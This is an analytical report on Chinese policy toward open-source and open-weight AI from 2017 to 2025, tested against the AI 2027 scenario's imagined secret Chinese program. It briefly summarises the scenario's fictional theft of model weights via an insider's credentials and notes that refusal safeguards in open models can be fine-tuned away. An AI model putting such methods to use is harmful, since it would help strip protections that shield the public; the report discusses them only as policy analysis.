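# Chinese Government Policy on Open-Source AI Models, and What It Says About a Secret State AI Program

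## Open-weight models, Chinese policy documents and the AI 2027 scenario

The Chinese Communist Party and the state use plans, speeches and rules to encourage companies and laboratories to share AI technology publicly, subject to security conditions. National plans have promoted open-source technology since 2017. Since 2025, official texts have also supported the release of AI models whose weights anyone may download. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading suppliers of these models.

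China's policy on open-source AI has drawn attention abroad partly because it seems to contradict a well-known forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a Chinese government that merges its AI companies into one closed national program and steals the best American model. Such a secret program may still be compatible with releasing other models for free download. Whether it is depends on what a developer gives up by releasing weights, how far a given Chinese policy document binds anyone, and what the scenario claims.

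### Weights, APIs and open source

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model takes months and many thousands of chips, but copying the file takes only a fast connection and, for the largest models, a few terabytes of storage.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes a gradient of access to AI models, from those only the developer can use to those anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American companies, sell access to their best models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to servers the developer controls, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can log requests, refuse a customer, quickly add a filter or switch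 the model off.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Users run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer does not see what they do with it. Many specialists reserve the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and training code. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers release this much. With the weights alone, an outsider can run the model and adapt it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. The outsider cannot repeat the original training or inspect the data used for it.

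Licence terms vary as well. In 2024, Alibaba limited some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research use, and in December of that year DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 both companies moved to standard permissive licences, which allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made Chinese open weights famous, under the MIT licence.

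Nobody can recall an open-weight release. The developer can take down the download page, but copies on other machines keep working without any connection to the developer, and the Apache licence's permissions are perpetual and irrevocable. Nobody knows where all the copies are, and Meinhardt and colleagues found no central source with complete data on their spread. Researchers estimate it from download counts, usage figures at some cloud services, and the number of derivative models users upload to sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Each derivative is a new file with a new name and much the same abilities as the original. In September 2025, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face.

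*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so someone who has the model file may still be unable to use it well. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the online essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* argues that such safeguards offer little protection in an open model, because users can fine-tune them away.

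Kokotajlo and colleagues use a fictional model, Agent-3-mini, to illustrate the difference between using a model on a company's servers and having its weights. The leading American company puts Agent-3-mini on sale in July 2027, even though an outside evaluator fine-tuned it on public data about biological weapons and got alarmingly good instructions for amateurs. Terrorists can do little with the model on the company's servers because it resists jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its refusals). But the government in the story believes that if terrorists obtained the weights, there would be a significant chance that they could destroy civilization.

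An open-weight release discloses only one finished model. The developer can keep private the training data, the research behind the model and any stronger successor in internal testing. A country's companies could publish weights every month and still withhold their best system. For anyone looking for a hidden program, the number of releases matters less than how close the released models come to the frontier, the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.

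### How far a Chinese policy text commits anyone

Chinese authorities issue texts of very different rank, and English-language coverage tends to call all of them "policy". Seven types matter here.

| Type of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Everyone in the country | Export Control Law, 2020 |
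| Five-Year Plan | The Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council (the cabinet) drafts, the legislature approves | Ministries and local governments; companies only indirectly | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 to 2030 |
| State Council Opinion | The State Council | Ministries and local governments | Opinions on the AI+ initiative, August 2025 |
| Ministry action plan | One ministry, or several jointly | The ministry's own offices and their local counterparts | Industry ministry's three-year AI plan, December 2017 |
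| Draft for comment | The agency preparing a rule | Nobody, until the agency issues a final text | Export-control draft, October 2026 |
| Leader's speech | The leader | Nobody in law; officials treat it as guidance | Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| Diplomatic proposal | The leader or the foreign ministry, for a foreign audience | Nobody | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |

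A policy document's title is a poor guide to its rank. The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a proposal to other countries and assigns no task to a Chinese ministry, although a ministry's work program can also be called an "action plan."

Companies face penalties only under laws and the formal regulations and rules based on them, such as the measures on generative AI services that seven agencies issued in 2023. Five-Year Plans and State Council Opinions work through the bureaucracy instead. Officials read them to learn what their superiors want and respond with their own plans, subsidies, pilot projects and purchases, so a company is more likely to encounter the policy as an offer of money than as a command. Since 2006, the Five-Year Plans have divided their numerical targets into binding ones, which governments are accountable for meeting, and expected ones. MERICS, a Berlin research institute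 that studies China, reports the view of some observers that planning numbers serve mainly as signals to Party cadres and firms of where the central leadership wants them to direct their efforts. The detailed roadmaps are in sectoral and provincial documents, so a sentence on open source in a national plan is a reason to look for the ministry and provincial documents that follow it.

A speech by Xi has no legal force, but it can matter more than many texts that do. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that speechwriters choose the words with great care, and people across the system then attach their own projects to those words because a link to Xi helps in anything from a regulatory fight to a major grant application. Many of the words are open to interpretation, so their effect depends heavily on who takes them up and for what purpose. Sheehan compares each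 phrase with its earlier appearances, treating stock phrases as confirmation of the existing line and departures from them as news.

Diplomatic proposals deserve more caution because they are written for foreign audiences and their promises often depend on budgets not yet approved. China has made helping poorer countries with AI central to its diplomacy, but Sheehan suspects it will deliver less than it did through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure program, mainly because the economy has slowed and government revenue has fallen.

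Nobody has to comply with a draft for comment until the agency issues a final version, and the agency may rewrite or abandon the text before then. But the draft is useful evidence of what the agency was prepared to propose in public, under its own name.

To judge how strong a signal is, it helps to ask who issued the text, whether it orders a named body to act (preferably by a date), whether money or enforceable rules have followed, and how hard the policy would be to reverse. The verbs are a quick way to check whether a text gives orders. Chinese documents are full of "encourage" (鼓励) and "support" (支持), which permit and invite companies to act but don't require them to.

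The sentence encouraging open source in Xi's July 2026 speech comes from China's most senior leader, but it orders nobody to do anything and comes with no money or rule. Webster is certain that the government could reverse course and stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Such a step would affect only future models, since those already released cannot be recalled. It would also hurt China diplomatically, because open models are, in Sheehan's judgment, its biggest selling point on the global stage. By contrast, a new entry in China's catalogue of export-restricted technologies comes from a ministry, in technical language that few newspapers quote, but it requires every exporter of the listed technology to get a licence.

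### 安全, 开放 and 开源

Translation adds another difficulty, because the word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually refers to accidents and to systems that escape human control, and security to hackers, spies and hostile states. A Chinese official can mean any of these, or several at once, but translators have to choose a word. Sheehan observes that official English versions switch between the two with little consistency. When a document requires that AI be 安全, the translator's choice may lead readers to think of censors and soldiers if it is "security", or alignment researchers if it is "safety". The term is also commonly used for political and social content. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", with some material on data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

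The word often appears with 可控, "controllable", in the stock phrase 安全可控, "secure and controllable". Sheehan traces a change in the meaning of "controllable". In the 2010s, officials used it for a vague idea of national control over the whole chain of AI technology. From the early 2020s, an explicit concern that humans might lose control of AI appeared alongside that idea, and officials now also use the word in the context of industrial control. The longer phrase "always under human control" is less ambiguous because it refers to humans controlling AI. Sheehan believes this phrase first appeared in a 2021 document on AI ethics from an expert committee under the science ministry. It reappeared in 2023 in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

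"Openness" and "open source" are also easy to confuse in Chinese policy documents. 开放 (*kaifang*) means open in general, and since the late 1970s it has been the standard term for opening the economy to foreign trade and investment. 开源 (*kaiyuan*) is the technical term for "open source". Sheehan warns that Chinese officials invoke "openness" when they promote all kinds of things to the world, so a promise of "open cooperation in AI" may have nothing to do with weights. The two words also occur together, as "open source and openness", which Webster traces to the national AI plan of 2017. There the phrase referred to open-source development and sharing advances across sectors. It could not have referred to large language models, because Google researchers had published the paper behind that technology only a few days earlier. Today the phrase also covers open weights. The 2017 wording is therefore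 good evidence of a long-standing preference for sharing technology, but no evidence of a decision that year about model weights.

### The Chinese program in the scenario

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 on April 3, 2025. It is a month-by-month story with two endings, and its authors describe much of it as guesswork. They invented two companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese firms. OpenBrain's successive models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on.

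In the AI 2027 scenario, China's General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing until mid-2026. By then, American export controls on chips and a lack of government support have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer put off the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The General Secretary then "finally commits fully to the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid".

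Kokotajlo and colleagues then describe a nationalization of Chinese AI research that happens in stages. At first, companies only share ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of 2026, they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers. Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. Meanwhile, the state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which the scenario describes as the largest in the world. The zone will hold a giant data center and secure offices and housing, where the researchers will eventually move.

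The text gives the following figures.

| Date in the story | China's share of world AI compute | Share of China's compute working for DeepCent | Share of China's compute inside the zone | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 12% | almost 50% | no figure, but over 80% of new chips go there | about six months |
| February 2027 | no figure | no figure | 40% | no figure |
| August 2027 | 10% | "almost all" | 60% | two months |

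The "almost 50%" of mid-2026 counts compute working for the collective, wherever it is located. It is easy to confuse with compute in the zone, which at that point is still at least a year away from having enough chips to fill it. The "almost all" of August 2027 is hard to reconcile with a note in the same text, which puts 75% of national compute under DeepCent, with 60% in the zone and 15% elsewhere. The short summary on the AI 2027 website also differs from the full scenario, which is the better authority. In the summary, the zone alone holds 10% of the world's compute and receives all of China's new chips. In the full scenario, 10% is the entire country's share, and the proportion of new chips going to the zone starts at just over 80% and passes 90% by the end of 2026.

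Compute alone does not close the gap, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its leaders expect to succeed only once, and after debating whether to take Agent-1, they decide to wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. According to an appendix, the attackers use an insider's credentials to copy the file from 25 servers in 25 pieces of about 100 gigabytes each, and finish in under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little immediate damage because China has by then cut the zone's external connections and separated its staff into isolated groups.

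The theft helps DeepCent but doesn't put it ahead. By August 2027, its AI systems make Chinese research ten times faster than it would be with unaided humans, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. China has also lost its last spy, and DeepCent must then train its own models. China's leaders expect to lose the race, so they start seeking an arms control treaty.

Kokotajlo and colleagues regard their account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. But that grounding comes mostly from trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. No one can extrapolate a leader's change of mind from such trends, so the one in mid-2026 is more speculative than its early date suggests.

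Open weights play almost no part in AI 2027. In early 2026 of the scenario, an unnamed open-weights model is one of several that match Agent-0. The scenario uses DeepSeek's real models to measure China's lag and as examples of technique, but doesn't discuss why the company gives them away. In one ending, activists "talk about UBI and open source" (UBI is universal basic income). AI 2027 never shows DeepCent publishing weights or the government telling it to stop. Readers have to infer the end of open release from the merger and the sealed data center.

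Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the omission in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. In the scenario, the best open models trail the leading companies by a year or two, which is about as long as the leap from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. When the leaders pass human level, open models are only somewhat better than those of 2025 and too weak to act as a check. Alexander also expects governments to worry about hacking before they worry about biological weapons. Once AI becomes good at cyberwarfare, he expects companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to come under pressure to stop releasing models until they are sure nobody can turn them into hacking tools.

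The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* objects that such scenarios ignore or vastly downplay the role open models are likely to play. The weak point in Alexander's argument is the assumed lag. If Chinese companies publish models only a few months behind the frontier, open models are no longer negligible when the leap begins. The argument also concerns whether open models would change the outcome, not whether Chinese leaders would want to end their release. The scenario does not explain what China gains from open release now, so it does not explain what would make the leadership give it up. The nearest thing to a reason is the pressure over hacking, which comes from Alexander's commentary.

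### Five claims to check

The AI 2027 scenario can be reduced to five claims about the Chinese program that can be compared with events. As of December 2026, the scenario's dates for some of these have passed. The theft is set later, and the merger would be only half complete.

1. The leadership is convinced. By mid-2026 the General Secretary regards the race to AGI as worth a full national commitment. Official support for AI in factories and hospitals would not confirm this, since the leader in the story favors industry before his conversion too. Better evidence would be plans or budgets that treat AGI itself as the goal.

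2. The laboratories have merged. By the end of 2026 rival companies share weights and divide up work under one lead firm. Signs against it would include separate flagship models, competition for the same customers and staff, and companies that raise money independently. Open release complicates this test, because firms that publish their weights already share them with every competitor. The scenario's claim is about private sharing on state instructions.

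3. Compute is concentrated. Almost half of national AI compute serves one project by mid-2026, and more than 80% of new chips go to one site. This is the most physical of the claims and the hardest to hide, given that the site would draw about two gigawatts of power by February 2027. Policy on open source has almost no bearing on it.

4. The program is secret. By February 2027 the main data center has no outside connections and its staff work in compartments. Here the record on open weights is most relevant. If Chinese companies publish models close to the best they have, there is little left to hide. If a wide gap opens between what they publish and what they use internally, the claim gains support even while downloads continue.

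5. Progress depends on theft. DeepCent catches up by running a stolen American model, and the authors date the theft to February 2027. Outsiders would probably learn of such an operation from the victim or from its government. An open release could offer indirect evidence, since independent researchers can examine published weights and compare them with the developer's account of how it trained the model.

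## Open source in Chinese technology policy, 2017 to 2024

The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan on July 20, 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The plan set goals up to 2030, including making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by that year. It does not mention large language models, but it covers open source, along with robots, chips, speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and courts.

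### The 2017 plan and its platforms

Three of the plan's four basic principles concern technological leadership, systematic planning and the leading role of the market. The fourth is headed "Open-Source and Open" in the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

The text under that heading is three sentences long. The first calls for advocating "the concept of open-source sharing" and for companies, universities and research institutes to innovate jointly. The second calls for military and civilian bodies to convert each other's technology to their own uses and share resources for innovation. The third calls for China to take part in AI research and governance worldwide. So the sharing was to happen largely among Chinese institutions, including military ones, and the principle doesn't require anyone to make results public.

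The principle of systematic planning, two paragraphs earlier, refers to the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Officials now use "new whole-of-nation system" for a similar idea, pooling state, company and research resources behind a strategic technology. China's national AI policy has therefore included both central mobilization and open source since 2017, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict between them. This weakens any argument that a government that praises open source cannot also want a closed national project.

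In 2017, open-source AI mainly meant software frameworks, the ready-made code that engineers use to build and train models. Frameworks are separate from the weights that training produces. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch became the most widely used frameworks. *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) reports that Baidu released China's first open-source equivalent, PaddlePaddle, in 2016.

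The State Council wanted more platforms of this kind. Its list of basic infrastructure starts with open-source hardware and software for AI, including common computing frameworks for deep learning and other methods, and cloud services that work with users' devices. The list also includes public data libraries and standard test sets. Leading companies were to build open-source software platforms on which small and medium-sized firms could develop their own products. The State Council set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, but it set no numerical targets for open source.

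The science ministry turned the idea of platforms into a program. It issued the rules in August 2019, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated them as *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). In principle, each branch of AI, such as speech recognition or the smart home, would get one platform. Companies applied, experts assessed the applications, and the ministry chose the winners. Baidu, Tencent and the image-recognition company Megvii were among the builders.

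The ministry encouraged these companies to release open-source software but expected them to provide most of the money themselves. It allowed them to charge for technology and counted an open interface as one way of providing "open, shared services", so a company could apparently run an approved open platform much as OpenAI now runs its API. Under the strictest provisions, which concern supervision, each company must report annually, and the ministry will close a platform if the company can no longer do the job or if the platform has "a negative effect on society". The second ground gives the ministry wide discretion, but the text is still narrower than CSET's summary, which describes a right to close any platform at any time for any reason.

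### Protection against American supply cuts

Chinese officials turned to open source long before 2017 because they worried about foreign software. In the early 2000s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a government-funded version of the open-source operating system Linux meant to replace Microsoft Windows. In 2014, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promoted OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, among state-owned enterprises. The ministry also endorsed open source in its software plan for 2016 to 2020, though *Can You Nationalize Open Source*, an August 2020 essay in the newsletter Interconnected, describes the relevant passages as closer to proclamations than to initiatives.

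The American measures against Huawei made the worry urgent. In May 2019 the company lost its licence to use Google's Android operating system on its phones and stepped up work on a replacement, HarmonyOS. In June 2020, students at Chinese universities that the US government had blacklisted for military ties lost access to MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations and simulations.

Open source is a partial defense against such cuts, because code that anybody may copy is much harder to take back than a proprietary licence. Arcesati and Meinhardt found that American export controls had mostly not applied to open-source software and hardware, except for encryption code. Even if a foreign project stopped serving Chinese users, they could keep running the version they had. The newsletter chinapolicy gives the example of Kubernetes, Google's open-source software for managing large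 cloud applications, which holds around 70% of the Chinese market. Chinese firms have built tools and support services on top of it, and these would still work if the firms lost access to new versions.

Users who lose access to an open-source project stop getting its updates, and most projects are hosted on a few foreign websites. The largest is GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub is owned by Microsoft and has to obey American sanctions. In 2019 it restricted the accounts of users in Iran, Cuba and North Korea, and Chinese programmers could see that the same might happen to them. Wang Xiaodong, an official at China's National Information Center, said in 2021 that sanctions could cut off updates overnight.

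MIIT responded by paying for a domestic code host. It invited bids for an open-source hosting platform in May 2020 and announced the winner on July 14, according to CnTechPost's *China builds code hosting platform with Gitee to replace GitHub* (2020). The contract went to a ten-member consortium that included OSChina, Huawei, universities and research institutes. Its proposal was based on Gitee, a site OSChina had run since 2013. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Government Touts Homegrown Alternative to GitHub* put Gitee at 5 million registered members, compared with more than 40 million for GitHub the year before. The contract's value is undisclosed.

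Interconnected called the tender perhaps the ministry's first concrete involvement in open source, and predicted it would fail to attract the best engineers, who go where the best code and colleagues are. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with programmers, more than 84,000 people followed the topic of GitHub at the time and 243 followed Gitee. Gitee's ties to the government were another handicap. The South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code* reported that Gitee later closed its public projects temporarily to review them, and announced that staff would check every new one by hand before it went public. The prediction has held up well. By 2026, according to chinapolicy, Gitee had around 14 million users and GitHub 150 million. The government still encourages Chinese developers to work on the foreign sites, where they can use other people's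 code and gain influence over projects, so Gitee serves mainly as a backup.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the computer maker Inspur, China Merchants Bank and about 30 others founded the OpenAtom Foundation in Beijing in June 2020, with MIIT's backing. It was China's first open-source foundation, a non-profit that takes in software projects from companies, holds the rights to them and organizes their development. A bank or ministry may hesitate to depend on code that one company controls, and a foundation makes the same code look like shared property. OpenAtom also sits on national standards committees, which helps its projects qualify for state purchasing.

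OpenAtom's constitution and leadership suggest that its independence is limited. The constitution accepts the Communist Party's "comprehensive leadership", and the foundation's Party branch answers to a committee at an MIIT agency. The chairman before 2024, the one who took over that year and the one elected in March 2026 had all worked for the ministry. Cheung (2024), in *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy*, stresses that more than 45% of OpenAtom's staff had ties to the Party in 2022 (33.3% were Party members and 11.9% belonged to the Communist Youth League). This is weaker evidence, since membership is common among educated professionals in China.

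OpenAtom's best-known projects are two operating systems that originated at Huawei. OpenHarmony, the open version of HarmonyOS, is for phones, cars and household devices, and openEuler is for servers. MIIT told the legislature in 2022 that it had promoted open-source foundations, beginning with OpenAtom, to improve mobile operating systems. The policy has had a measurable result on servers, where openEuler accounted for 57.3% of newly installed operating systems in China in 2025. Foreign training frameworks have been harder to replace. PyTorch and TensorFlow together have about 64% of Chinese developers, while PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore each have about 11%.

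### The plans of 2021

The 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2021 and covering 2021 to 2025, was the first national Five-Year Plan to include open source. CSET's *China's 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) notes that the plan contains relatively few quantitative targets for such a broad document. MIIT and the State Council issued more specialized plans later in 2021.

| Plan | Issuer and date | What it supports | Target for open source |
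|---|---|---|---|
| 14th Five-Year Plan | Approved by the legislature, March 2021 | Open-source communities in digital technology; open-source algorithms for AI | None |
| Software and IT services plan | MIIT, November 2021 | A larger open-source ecosystem, with OpenAtom as an achievement to build on | Two or three communities with global influence by 2025 |
| Digital economy plan | State Council, December 2021 | Open-source communities, platforms and projects based on Chinese core technology | None |

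The software plan is the most specific. It uses the term "open source" 27 times, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and its target has a number and a date. But the target also calls for "global influence", which has no obvious measure, so officials could declare success on almost any evidence. The plan's commercial goals are easier to check. Xinhua's *China releases development plan for software sector* (2021) gives the goals for 2025 as more than 100 software companies with annual revenue above 10 billion yuan and more than a million industrial applications.

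The open-source algorithms in the Five-Year Plan are the closest of these items to today's models. But an algorithm is a method, and a company can publish it without releasing the weights trained with it. None of the three plans makes the release of trained models a separate goal.

Chinese researchers gave self-reliance as a reason for this support. *国际开源发展经验及其对我国开源创新体系建设的启示* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a study of open-source development abroad published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called an open-source innovation system an important path to self-reliance. Cost was another reason. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, argues that open source lets China spread the cost and risk of new technology over many participants, while its users gradually get rid of foreign code they cannot control.

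The Chinese government favored open source before 2020, as Red Flag Linux and the 2017 plan show, although Cheung traces the emphasis to that year, when fear of depending on Western platforms took hold. Policy changed in practice in 2020, when MIIT began to build institutions and pay for some of them, mainly to protect China's access to code, much of which came from abroad. The documents of 2019 to 2021 contain little about giving Chinese models to the rest of the world, which serves a different purpose.

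### Rules, diplomacy and draft laws

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. China's language-model industry first benefited from open weights as a user, much as its software industry had with Linux.

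Chinese regulators moved quickly on generative AI, but they regulated services. The interim measures of July 2023, which took effect in August, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, a provider must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Applications must display the name of the underlying model and its filing number. By the end of 2025, providers had filed 748 services and registered another 435 applications.

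A developer that only uploads weights, without running a chatbot or an API for the Chinese public, doesn't appear to fall under the filing rule. chinapolicy describes a duty on providers of public-facing services and mentions none for publishing weights alone. If another company downloads the model and builds a public chatbot with it, that company becomes the provider and has to file. The gap is smaller in practice because the large developers also run public services and must file those. Still, the measures don't appear to cover a capable model that anyone can download and no company operates, which is the case that matters most for security.

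The measures also commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. The clause gives officials a basis for both promoting and restricting AI, but no rule for choosing between the two. In 2023, a regulator could have cited it either to leave open weights alone or to stop them.

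Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 mentions open source in a single line, as part of an appeal for countries to share AI knowledge and technology. Meinhardt and colleagues place the initiative in a Chinese diplomatic campaign for "equal rights to develop and use AI", an implied contrast with American export controls and closed models. The line is not binding, but it matters because it offered open source to other countries as a public good, whereas earlier plans had presented it mainly as a way to strengthen China.

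Legal scholars went further than the government, circulating their own drafts of a national AI law in 2024 that proposed lighter liability for developers of open-source AI. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, made a similar case in June 2025, arguing that open models need different rules from closed ones. Fu wants the state to sort open models by risk and divide responsibility among the developer, the hosting platform, the company that deploys the model and the user. Fu adds that open projects have controls of their own, since outsiders can inspect them and find flaws sooner. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, so it would gain from such rules. The argument about outside inspection is also stronger for ordinary defects than for dangerous abilities, because outsiders who find a flaw in published weights cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

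No government body had issued the scholars' drafts, so they had even less standing than an agency's draft for comment. The proposed relief has not become law. In 2026, chinapolicy surveyed the rules on open source and found the filing regime for services, voluntary national standards, sector rules and enforcement campaigns by the internet regulator, but no general AI law.

Most of the formal rule-making on open source in 2024 was more routine. In January the central bank issued three standards on the terminology, management and evaluation of open-source software in finance. A national standard with a 2024 number took effect in March 2025. It describes how open-source licences are structured and which are compatible with each other, so that state buyers can understand the terms they are accepting. These standards treat open source as software that banks and government offices already use and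 need to manage.

### How strong the support was by late 2024

Open source had strong support from senior state bodies, but the measures ordered in policy texts were much weaker. The State Council and the legislature had both endorsed it, and nobody of comparable rank had spoken against it. The science ministry had to approve platforms, and MIIT had to cultivate communities. No national document from these years required a company to publish the weights of a frontier model, and none set money aside for doing so.

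MERICS (2025) found that the heaviest state support in AI goes to semiconductors, where costs are highest and American controls are most restrictive, while models and applications get a favorable environment but less direct aid. Some of the semiconductor money went to open source. Shanghai subsidized companies that worked with RISC-V, a free design standard for processors, because it could reduce dependence on chip designs licensed from abroad. Support for model developers was mostly indirect, through state funding for the universities that trained their engineers, public AI research and some computing infrastructure. Meinhardt and colleagues note an exception: some local governments increasingly offer money to AI organizations that work with open-source communities. State bodies have also bought a share in Z.ai, a Beijing company that publishes its weights, but buying a share is different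 from paying the company to publish.

Baidu's conduct is the best evidence that companies did not treat the policy as an instruction. Baidu had built PaddlePaddle, co-founded OpenAtom and invested in Gitee, so few companies were closer to the official open-source program. Yet it kept its leading language models closed throughout 2023 and 2024, and its chief executive was among the most vocal Chinese advocates of proprietary models. It changed course only in June 2025, under commercial pressure from the success of open competitors.

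The government could have restricted the release of model weights in 2024 without changing the 2017 plan or the 14th Five-Year Plan, since both would still have applied to frameworks, operating systems and chip designs. No rule stopped developers from publishing weights, and several did so for their own reasons. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and had received little or no direct state support, released the weights of V3 on December 26, 2024.

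## DeepSeek and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, January to July 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, less than four weeks after V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost. A week later, the American chip company Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US stock market history. By the end of July, China's premier was promoting open-source AI to foreign governments at a Shanghai conference that issued a 13-point plan that included open source.

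The companies moved first. DeepSeek had been releasing capable models for months before any national leader took public notice of it.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2024 | DeepSeek | Releases V2 |
| June and September 2024 | Alibaba | Releases Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek | Releases V3 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek | Releases R1 |
| January 20, 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Holds a symposium that DeepSeek's founder attends |
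| February 17, 2025 | Xi Jinping | Meets private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder |
| March 4, 2025 | The legislature's spokesperson | Praises DeepSeek and its open-source approach |
| April 29, 2025 | Alibaba | Releases Qwen3 |
| June 2025 | Baidu | Releases the weights of Ernie 4.5 |
| July 11, 2025 | Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup | Releases Kimi K2 |
| July 26, 2025 | Li Qiang and the World AI Conference | Speech and Global AI Governance Action Plan |
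| July 28, 2025 | Z.ai | Releases GLM-4.5 |

### Why companies gave their models away

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it, explained the company's reasons in a July 2024 interview, half a year before R1. The interview appeared in Chinese under a brand of the business site 36Kr, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation. DeepSeek had just set off a price war in China with V2, which cost 1 yuan to run per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the saving came from a new internal design that cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual level.

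The interviewers asked why DeepSeek would publish an invention that its rivals could copy. Liang answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology changes this fast, and that OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He said the company's lasting advantage was its staff, who learned as they worked. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, he said, and engineers took pride in seeing others follow their ideas. He replied "We will not change to closed source" when the interviewers pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models.

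Translators disagree about one sentence in that answer. ChinaTalk's version says that open source gives a company a "cultural attraction". *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity from the week R1 became famous, uses "soft power" instead, which sounds closer to national prestige. The first reading fits the context better, since Liang was talking about engineers and the respect of their peers.

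Recruiting mattered to DeepSeek because it competed for staff with much larger companies. According to Liang, the team behind V2 consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students from leading universities, and included nobody who had returned from abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at other Chinese laboratories similarly see open release as a way to gain credibility with AI researchers around the world.

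A shortage of chips gave DeepSeek another reason to publish its weights, though the evidence for it is less direct. A company that keeps its weights private must answer every customer's request on chips it owns or rents. If it publishes them, cloud companies and users can supply the chips. Liang told the interviewers that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and never money. He also said that selling cloud services was not the main goal and that he wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models. He did not say that DeepSeek published its weights to save chips, but publishing them suited a small laboratory with no cloud business. Meinhardt and colleagues find that both DeepSeek and Z.ai rely on other companies' computing infrastructure to reach customers.

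Alibaba, by contrast, is China's largest cloud provider. Most organizations that adopt a large model need somewhere to run it, so releasing Qwen's weights for free can bring Alibaba paying cloud customers. The company markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for companies and names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca as clients. Singapore's national AI program later chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which could send customers across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud.

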